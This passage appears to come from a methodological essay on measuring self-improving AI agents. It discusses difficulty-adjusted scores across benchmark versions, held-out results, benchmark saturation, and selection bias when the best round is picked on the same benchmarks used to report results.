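If researchers keep a frozen copy of each benchmark version, they can also test later agents on earlier versions. An agent that beats Kimi on all five versions is probably better at this kind of work. But tasks designed around existing agents' failures can favor a new agent with different weaknesses. CUA-SEE's shared benchmark reduces this problem by drawing on several agents' runs and avoiding changes aimed at one agent's mistakes.

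To make scores from different benchmark versions comparable, the Lean system reruns the best agent on the new benchmark after each update and multiplies a difficulty coefficient by the ratio of that agent's old score to its new one. If the agent solves 40% of the old benchmark and 32% of the new one, a coefficient of 1 rises to 1.25. An agent that solves 36% of the new benchmark then gets an adjusted score of 45%. This assumes that the new problems are harder by the same factor for every agent.

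Li, Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption fails. One agent solved 61.8% of the active benchmark in generation 2, and another solved 32.9% in generation 9. Multiplying these scores by the coefficients for those generations, 1.11 and 2.07, gives adjusted scores of 69% and 68%. On the held-out problems, however, the first agent solved 38.9% and the second solved 11.9%, slightly fewer than the starting agent did. Rerunning several agents after each update would show whether the adjustment holds for agents other than the one used to set it.

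A fixed outside benchmark gives a more direct answer, and Absolute Zero, R-Zero and the Lean system all report results on at least one. Such a benchmark can saturate, as miniF2F nearly has for Goedel-Architect. It also loses some of its independence when researchers use it to pick the best agent. The 45.1% in the Lean experiment is the best of nine held-out results, and Li, Huang and colleagues' main comparison picks each method's best round using the same benchmarks on which it reports results. Someone running these loops without those benchmark results might stop at a worse point.

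An outside benchmark can also be too broad to reveal a failure. When Pu and colleagues let through 40% of faulty programs, the solver's accuracy on the kind of task it was training on fell to 0.4%, but its average over a wider mix of tests rose slightly, from 31.3% to 32.9%.
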